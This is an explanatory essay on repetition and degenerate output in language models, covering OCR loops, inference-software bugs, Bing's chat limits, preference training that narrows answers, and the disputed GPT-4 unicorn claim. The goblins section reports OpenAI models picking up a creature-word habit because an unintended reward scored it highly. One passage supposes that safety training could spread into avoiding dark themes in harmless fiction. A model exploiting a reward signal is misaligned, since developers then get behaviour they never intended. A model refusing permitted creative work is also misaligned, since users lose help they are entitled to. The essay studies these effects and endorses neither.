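Libraries use models to transcribe scanned pages, and loops are easier to count in this setting because many models can transcribe the same pages. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* compares such models on 2,165 expert-transcribed pages from six natural-history volumes of the 18th and 19th centuries. (BHL stands for Biodiversity Heritage Library, and OCR for optical character recognition.) *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) reports that 19 of the 26 models in the leaderboard's November 2026 edition looped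 on at least one page, and the worst looped on more than 6% of pages.

One of these pages was blank, but the model OvisOCR2 wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", a sentence often used to display typefaces, and repeated it 1,490 times until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. Three other models also wrote this sentence when given a blank page, but only once.

Nineteen of the 26 models looped at least once, so loops are widespread among them but not necessarily frequent. A model that loops on one page in 2,000 has about a two-in-three chance of looping at least once in 2,165 pages. In the runs that van Strien analysed more closely, 749 of roughly 41,000 pages looped, or 1.8%, a rate that would spoil about 18,000 pages in a collection of a million. OvisOCR2 looped on 55 pages and dots.ocr on 84.

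Some of these loops may depend on how people run the models. A contributor to a BHL forum discussion, *What new OCR tools can offer BHL*, wrote that local document-reading models get stuck in loops "at least when quantized", meaning with their parameters stored less precisely so that they run faster on a desktop computer. Quantization changes the model, but users do it to suit their hardware, so a loop that appears only in the quantized version falls between a model fault and a serving fault.

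Van Strien mainly looks at how to find loops when only the saved text remains. One check compresses the last 500 bytes of each output and flags the output if they shrink to less than 30% of their original size, since repetitive text compresses well. It caught 736 of the 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. These results somewhat overstate the check's accuracy, because van Strien chose the thresholds on the same pages. On a second set of 7,650 outputs, the check caught 392 of 412 loops, with 75 false alarms. Most of the false alarms he read in this set were tables, which often contain rows of empty cells. The check also misses loops that count upwards, because the numbers change each time.

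A simpler method is to count the outputs that reach the token limit, but this can greatly overstate looping. When models transcribed historical newspapers with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the transcriptions of 190 pages reached the limit, but fewer than half of them were loops. The other pages contained more text than the limit allowed.

### Faults in the software

ChatGPT gave incoherent answers for several hours on 20 and 21 February 2024. Developers reported nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the failure to an optimization introduced on 20 February. The inference kernels, small programs that carry out the model's calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. A language model handles tokens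 as numbers, and the software began choosing slightly wrong numbers.

A slightly wrong token number is a serious error, because tokens with neighbouring numbers can be unrelated words. OpenAI's status page reported normal operation about seven and a half hours after it first mentioned the problem. Retraining a model that quickly would be hard, so the quick recovery fits OpenAI's explanation that the fault was in the software.

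Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a much more detailed account of bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimizations, so a change can break the model on one kind of chip but not the others.

Starting on 5 August, a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly. Anthropic describes these answers as degraded without saying how, so they may not have been degenerate.

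Another bug clearly did produce degenerate text. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at the same time, but not customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

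The remaining bug affected the choice of the next token. Claude's software computed probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler for Google's chips converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic found the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed an error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

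Losing the top token does the most damage where the model is most certain. If a closing bracket has a probability of 0.999, losing it forces the software to choose among tokens that share the remaining 0.001, nearly all of them wrong. Where the top token has a probability of only 0.3, another token will often work just as well. A more capable model is therefore no safer from this kind of fault.

According to the postmortem, Claude's top-p threshold is typically 0.99 or 0.999. Loops should take longer to lock in at these settings than at the 0.9 that Chen and Wang tested.

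Anthropic's tests missed these problems for weeks. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can produce occasional nonsense, such as a stray token, and still answer benchmark questions correctly. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where users had encountered the problem. Since then, Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens.

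Some incidents have no such explanation. In August 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sent users gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite. *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and has resolved it, but the summary is labeled as AI-generated. Gizmodo (2026) reports that the Grok account on X called the problem a "rare temporary generation glitch" and cautions against relying on a chatbot to explain its own failures. It adds that the news site TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem.

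xAI doesn't appear to have published a cause. Sudden gibberish resembles ChatGPT's failure of 2024, so a serving fault is plausible. But a flawed update to the model, or simply too high a temperature, could produce the same kind of text.

### Microsoft's limit on long chats

Companies can also restrict how people use a model that behaves badly. Microsoft did this in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, or give unhelpful answers in a tone the company hadn't intended. It suspected this happened because a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

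On 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. These limits kept the model out of the situations in which it had misbehaved.

A limit of five questions and five replies per chat cuts off chats that are going well along with those that are going wrong. Microsoft had reported trouble from about 15 questions onwards, but the limit also ended every session that would have run to between 6 and 14. Microsoft defended the limit in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* by noting that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure understates how many chats were cut short, because the limit applied after only 10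 messages. Microsoft gave no figure for the share of chats longer than that.

Users lost the ability to build on a long conversation. Microsoft's post about the first week had itself described people using the chat to explore topics and for entertainment, in a few cases for two hours at a time. The limit led to a backlash on social media, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported. Within days Microsoft published a follow-up, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, which attributes the limit to a handful of cases and acknowledges that many users wanted longer chats back. Microsoft then loosened it in steps:

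| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Late February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The March figures come from a post by Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, which Digital Trends (2023) reproduced. Mehdi wrote that steady progress on quality had made the company confident enough to allow longer chats. The June limit, reported in Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023), was twice the length at which Microsoft had first seen repetition. This suggests that the model or the software had improved, or that Microsoft had decided to tolerate more failures. Microsoft published no rate of repetitive chats before or after the June increase, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

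### Why incident reports can't show a trend

The dates of these incidents are a poor guide to whether systems are failing less often, because the number of incidents also depends on how much people use a system. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day and 0.1% of them loop, which makes 1,000 loops a day. If a later version gives 100 million answers a day and 0.01% of them loop, it produces 10,000 loops a day. Users could then report ten times as many failures, even though each answer is a tenth as likely to loop.

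Coding tools may also now let a model work unattended for a long time, whereas a Bing session in 2023 ended after a few questions. Longer sessions give a model many more chances to get stuck. Striking failures, such as a model calling itself a disgrace to all universes, also get more public attention than dull ones, such as a model repeatedly confirming the name of a folder, which end up in forum posts.

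A failure rate depends on whether it counts requests, users or something else. Misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. The share of users is higher because someone who sends many messages has many chances to be affected. Even at a constant 0.8%, with each request equally at risk, a person who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. Google's "less than 1 percent" refers to traffic, which could mean messages, sessions or tokens, and there is no matching figure for an earlier or later model.

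To measure a trend, a developer would have to give successive models the same prompts, with the same length limit and definition of a loop, on software that works properly. It could publish the loop rates in each model's system card, which describes how the developer tested the model. The document-reading leaderboard already does part of this, since its models all transcribe the same pages. If later editions keep those pages and add new versions of the same models, they could show whether document-reading models are improving, but not whether chatbots or coding tools are.

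## How preference training makes answers more alike

A chatbot can be repetitive even if none of its answers contains a loop. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Each story is fluent, so a user who asked once would notice nothing wrong.

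Post-training can reduce repetition within answers while making separate answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of its post-training. The researchers generated 16 stories per prompt and scored their variety in wording and in meaning. The wording score, which counts distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning version. The base model may have scored low partly because it got stuck repeating phrases, which lowers the score. The meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more similar in content.

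Some preference training causes repetition loops. *ECHO* (2026) describes training Llama 2 7B to rank four candidate responses for a driving agent. On 600 new lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time, but nearly every text sampled from it degenerated into one repeated token. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this training, though some did so only after several times the original number of steps. The ranking scores did not reveal the failure, although a developer would notice it on reading any output. These results concern one ranking method.

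### How a small preference becomes a large one

In RLHF, developers adjust a model to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the original model.

The distance is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the model's answers, and β sets how strongly it counts. At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β × log(new / original) to be equal for all answers, which gives the standard result:

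new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model is equally likely to tell joke A or joke B, and A earns 0.1 more reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set β at 0.05. With that value, A becomes about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as B, so the model tells A 88% of the time. Two people who ask for a joke now hear the same one 79% of the time, up from 50%.

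A reward gap of 0.1 represents a very slight preference. Reward models usually assume that the odds of a rater choosing A over B are e raised to the reward gap, so a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters would choose A. The table shows how often the trained model would tell joke A at different values of β:

| Reward gap | Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 62% | 88% |
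| 0.2 | 55% | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 88% | 99.97% |

At β = 1, the model tells each joke as often as raters choose it. As β falls below 1, the model favours the majority's choice more strongly, until the minority's favourite almost disappears. This is useful if the less popular answer is a wrong answer to a factual question, but not if the raters simply have different tastes in jokes.

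Reward models may also account poorly for such differences in taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each answer or pair of answers in a large set of responses to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality.

### Raters prefer familiar text

If two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Many jokes or stories are about equally good, so preference training needn't favour one over another. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does favour some because raters prefer familiar wording, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge text more truthful when it is easy to process.

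To model this bias, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

true quality + α × log(original probability) + noise,

where the base model's probability for an answer stands for its familiarity and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the standard result gives

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

Without bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so equally good answers keep their original proportions. With any positive bias, γ is above 1 and the more familiar answers gain probability. For example, if three equally good jokes have original probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a γ of 3 changes them to 78%, 17% and 5%. Lowering the temperature to one third would change three token probabilities in the same way, but here the change applies to whole answers and is built into the model.

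Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings to see whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured probability with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so the association between probability and helpfulness is very unlikely to be chance.

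But part of it may reflect real quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also can't be combined with a β of 0.05 to predict how much a chatbot's answers will narrow, because they depend on HelpSteer's rating scale and on the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole answer.

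### Which training stage narrows the answers

Kirk and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of training stages. They trained LLaMA 7B to imitate reference summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF, using a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons. As a third method, they drew 16 summaries from the imitation model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries at a temperature of 1 for each of 500 posts.

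RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning, though they contradicted each other about as often as before. It also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries didn't make those for different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain that effect. RLHF did improve quality, since GPT-4 rated its summaries above those of the imitation model, even for news articles unlike the training posts.

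Two results limit what the study can establish. In preliminary tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. When they raised β in the summary task, variety fell further. The standard formula suggests the opposite, since a very large β should keep the model close to the more varied imitation model. But the formula describes an ideal endpoint that real training may not reach, so it is more useful for explaining why answers narrow than for predicting how much they narrow.

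More recent results show that imitation can narrow answers more than preference training does. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of meaning across 15 tasks for three versions of Olmo 3. The preference stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check. The changes below are in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%:

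| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version imitated reasoning from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost most of its variety at that stage, so DPO had little left to remove. The Instruct version started from the Think model after its imitation stage. It regained some variety from training on a wider range of sources, then lost it again under DPO. Differences in the training data are a plausible explanation for this contrast, but the versions differ in too many other ways to prove it.

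Zhang and colleagues found that both imitation and DPO reduced diversity in Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. On a poem task, the 70-billion-parameter base model had a diversity score of 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after imitation and 10.8% after DPO. But according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that imitation preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can leave a model less or more varied than the data it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

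RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily narrow answers much either. But RL-Zero models also gained less from training. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K's school-level word problems, compared with 93% for Think, and their stories were about as good as the base model's.

### When less variety is an improvement

Post-trained models can also give more similar answers because they make fewer mistakes. The base version of Olmo 3 solved 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt. If a model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, correcting the wrong ones makes the set more uniform and more useful.

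Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by comparing the variety of all answers with the variety of the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. Removing errors therefore explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval but little of it on IFEval. Even on HumanEval, Think's correct programs were similar in structure according to a measure designed for code.

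Losing variety among correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, which can improve accuracy. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, because Think gave nearly the same answer every time. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy, since the most common answer was often the misconception.

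Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't separate the two effects there. By one measure, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as 6.9 entirely different ones, and the finished models' 16 were as varied as 2.6. A judge model still chose the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, but it compared stories in pairs, so its choices didn't account for how similar a model's 16 stories were to each other. The finished models are therefore better for getting a single story but may not be for getting 16 ideas.

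### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose restoring variety through the prompt, using a method called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. A typical response to this request contains a range of jokes, whereas the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke. The method requires no retraining and works with commercial models.

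In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. People also rated the similarity of pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in variety came from asking for five at once, probably because the model can avoid repeating the jokes it has just written. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

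An independent test found no advantage for verbalized sampling on simple questions with many correct answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 78% of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 89% and 92%, respectively. Verbalized sampling may still help with writing poems, which is a different task from listing known answers.

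Much of the variety seems to remain available after post-training, but users have to ask for it. On the poem task, Tulu 3 after DPO kept about two thirds of its base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss of variety alone, mainly because stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered didn't restore it. But they didn't test prompts that ask for varied answers.

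Verbalized sampling increased diversity more in more capable models, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much as their smaller versions. A capable model can therefore give a wide range of answers to one prompt but nearly the same answer each time to another.

### Why different models give similar answers

Switching to another model may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same open-ended questions and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The similarity between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, was 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model gave identical mottos for a social media page about success.

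Typicality bias could produce such convergence even if developers never shared data or copied each other's models. Suppose two base models trained on similar text both give three jokes the probabilities used above, 50%, 30% and 20%. They tell the same joke 38% of the time. If preference training then sharpens both to 78%, 17% and 5%, this rises to 64%. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to test this.

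The best-known example from their study is a request for a metaphor about time. In a plot of answers from 25 models, they saw a large group comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers. They also reanalysed 2,150 answers from the original study and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. So one metaphor dominates, with many rare alternatives and no real second group. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tested, so it is a poor guide to other topics.

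Neither study asked people to write metaphors under the same conditions. If most people also chose a river, the models would be reproducing a human habit. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 avoids this weakness, because both versions answer the same questions.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a habit that grew over several generations of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

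The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that most of them were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. These responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

The instructions explain only part of this. OpenAI had also used a reward during reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. When its researchers compared answers to the same tasks, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had not intended to reward mentions of creatures, but the model learned to include them because they scored well.

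The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers written with them. Reused data could strengthen the effect. Developers often use answers from one round of training as examples to imitate in a later stage, so the next model can learn to copy a word that earned a high reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

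OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

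This is OpenAI's own account. It gives relative increases but not the share of answers that mention goblins, and that share may have stayed small. It also reports no experiment that removed only the reused examples, so their contribution is uncertain. Still, the habit grew from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 while the models became more capable, so greater capability doesn't by itself remove repetitive habits.

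An open model has a similar habit of writing stories that involve the name Elias and a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

### Is safety training to blame?

Preference training can narrow the range of a model's answers even without a safety goal. Kirk and colleagues' main result on diversity came from their summary experiment, which involved no safety training. The raters chose between summaries of Reddit posts using criteria for quality. The HelpSteer estimates of typicality bias come from ratings of helpfulness, and the goblins came from a reward for a playful style. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) nevertheless states that researchers widely attribute the sameness of models' answers to post-training driven by safety goals, and it cites Kirk and colleagues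 among others.

Safety training might make answers even more alike. Developers want consistent responses to dangerous requests, because a model that refuses 99 times and gives dangerous instructions once isn't safe. But this consistency might spread to harmless requests, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. For example, a model that has learned to avoid giving instructions for violence might also avoid dark themes in fiction.

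No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of safety training on the diversity of answers. Karouzos and colleagues didn't separate safety examples from the rest of Olmo 3's training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) says that no earlier study had systematically compared how training methods affect diversity and safety together. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) also says that little research has addressed how to make AI safe without making it uniform.

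Zhang and colleagues report that, in their tests, verbalized sampling increased variety without making models less safe. This suggests that a model can vary its answers to harmless requests and still handle harmful ones safely, but it doesn't show what made the answers uniform.

A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on the same preference data, with and without safety examples, and compare how varied their answers to harmless questions are. The test could also vary the safety examples, using datasets described in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). These were made for a different purpose and pair the same harmful requests with four sets of replies. The first set repeats a single refusal sentence, the second draws on ten such sentences, the third uses a model's own safe replies, and the fourth rewrites those replies in ten styles, from witty to technical. If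 the single refusal sentence made answers to harmless questions more alike and the varied replies did not, the cause would be the uniformity of the safety examples rather than safety training itself.

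## The claim that safety training weakened GPT-4

People who argue that safety training weakened GPT-4 often cite a talk by Sébastien Bubeck, who then led a machine-learning group at Microsoft Research. According to the blog post *GPT4 experiments*, he gave it at MIT on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the model. The talk accompanied *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper in which Bubeck and his colleagues described their tests of an early version of GPT-4.

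The claim about safety circulates online in listeners' summaries, which don't give Bubeck's exact words. The commenter PeterStuer gave one in *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a 2023 discussion that the user behnamoh started on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that Bubeck had asked each release Microsoft received from OpenAI to draw a unicorn, and that the drawings kept improving at first, then kept getting worse once OpenAI began to focus on safety. PeterStuer doesn't say how many drawings Bubeck made with each release, how Bubeck judged them or how he knew what OpenAI had changed.

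Other commenters made stronger claims. One wrote that the researchers had found GPT-4 became less competent the more OpenAI worked on aligning it. Another was certain that everything else about the model had deteriorated along with its drawings.

These statements mix three claims, from weakest to strongest: later versions of GPT-4 drew worse unicorns, safety training caused the decline, and safety training reduced GPT-4's general intelligence. The drawings could have worsened for another reason, and even if safety training was the cause, it might have harmed only the model's ability to draw.

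### The unicorn test

Bubeck described the origin of the test on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), in the same month as the talk. He had been giving GPT-4 mathematical puzzles and poems to analyse, but could never rule out that it had found the answers online. One night, because his three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, he asked it to draw one in TikZ, a language for adding figures to mathematical papers.

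A TikZ program is essentially a list of shapes and coordinates. To draw a unicorn, it might put an ellipse at (0, 0) for the body and a circle at (2, 1) for the head. The horn has to start near (2.2, 1.4), and a model that writes −2.2 instead puts it above the tail. GPT-4 wrote such programs without seeing the picture, so it had to get the positions right from the text alone.

Bubeck said that the drawing was imperfect but had the right parts of a unicorn, including a horn, a tail and legs. He was fairly sure that nobody had published a unicorn in TikZ, and said that further experiments had confirmed that GPT-4 drew it by itself. *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning* (Metz, 2023), a New York Times article, describes a follow-up in which the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again. GPT-4 did so, which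 required it to find the head among the remaining coordinates.

Bubeck had early access to GPT-4, but he seems to have studied it much as any user would. He used it through the Playground, OpenAI's web page for sending prompts to its models, and said in the podcast that his team didn't know exactly what data OpenAI had trained it on.

The version in the paper had less safety training than the public one. Metz reports that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content. It may still have had some preference training. A reader commenting under a critique of the paper on the blog of Marcus (2023), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, passed on gossip that this version came after RLHF but before rule-based reward modelling. In that later step, OpenAI used a separate classifier to check whether GPT-4 refused harmful requests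 and answered harmless ones, and used the result as an extra reward. This is weak evidence, but it fits Metz's account if the earlier RLHF aimed mostly at helpfulness. The same reader mentioned tests hidden in the paper's source files in which this version did worse than GPT-3 on toxicity.

### Criticism of the paper

Most critics objected to the paper's claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Metz defines as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Metz that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity. He added that the paper's introduction calls its approach subjective and informal. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois said that the paper shows interesting phenomena but makes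 "some really over-the-top claims". Ringer worried that such claims encourage people to trust deeply flawed systems. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Metz that people readily attribute human qualities to complicated machines, and that it wasn't clear whether GPT-4's text came from anything like human reasoning.

Outsiders also couldn't repeat the experiments, because they had no access to the early version. They knew little about how OpenAI had made it, either. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company kept such details secret mainly because of competition.

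Bubeck worked informally because, he said in the podcast, existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and its training data might have included the questions. Google had put a hidden code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, so that people could check whether a model had trained on it, and Bubeck said that GPT-4 had learned the code. He therefore preferred creative tasks with no answer to look up. He also accepted that GPT-4 was only a "lowercase" AGI, since it kept no memory from one session to the next and couldn't easily learn new concepts. According to Metz, Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of research at Microsoft, had been unsure how to describe the model's behaviour and chose "sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

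The critics' objections to the claim that GPT-4 was intelligent apply equally to the claim that it became less so. If a few drawings by a model that outsiders can't test are weak evidence of general intelligence, worse drawings by later versions are weak evidence of its loss. Many people who cite the unicorn as evidence against safety training accept a standard of proof that the critics rejected.

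### Did the drawings get worse?

Bubeck very likely saw some worse unicorns from later versions. It is harder to show that those versions were worse at drawing unicorns, because the same version can draw well on one attempt and badly on the next. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, told Metz that GPT-4's impressive behaviours "are not always consistent". Bubeck said that once GPT-4 makes a mistake, it tends to keep making mistakes that justify the first one. An early error in a drawing, such as a misplaced head, could therefore easily lead to more errors.

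If there are few drawings, their quality can quite often rise and then fall by chance. If four versions of the model were equally good at drawing unicorns and each drew one, there would be 24 possible orders of quality, and in 6 of them the drawings would improve up to some point and then get worse. This pattern would therefore appear a quarter of the time, even though the model's ability never changed. Bubeck may well have made many drawings with each version, in which case chance is a much less likely explanation.

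A later version might also draw worse unicorns by default and still be able to draw good ones. If post-training had trained GPT-4 to keep its answers short, it might write ten lines of TikZ where it used to write forty, and leave out the mane and the leg joints. A user who asked for more detail might then get the old quality back. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a different prompt similarly restored much of the variety that post-training had removed. To show that GPT-4 had lost the ability, Bubeck would have had to try other prompts.

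### Did safety training cause it?

The summary of the talk links safety training to the drawings only by timing, and OpenAI was changing other things in the same months. In a launch statement that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had spent six months aligning GPT-4 and had improved its factuality, steerability (how well users can direct its behaviour) and refusal to go outside guardrails. OpenAI's Ryan Lowe similarly told Fortune that about six months of fine-tuning made the model safer and easier to use.

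If OpenAI trained for all these goals together, we can't tell from the release dates which one made the unicorn drawings worse. Training for steerability could have done so by changing how much code the model writes in response to a short request. Preference training can also have side effects when it has no safety goal, as happened in Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiment.

Post-training may also explain why the drawings improved at first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent the months before the launch testing and improving it. Metz says only that Microsoft's first experiments took place in 2022. If they began after August, post-training made the unicorns better before it made them worse. The decline would then have come from some later part of post-training, which may or may not have been the safety part.

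Bubeck may have had information that he didn't publish, because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, which could have told his team what was new in each release. His opinion about the cause should therefore count for more than an outsider's guess, but neither company appears to have published a comparison of two versions of GPT-4 that differ only in their safety training.

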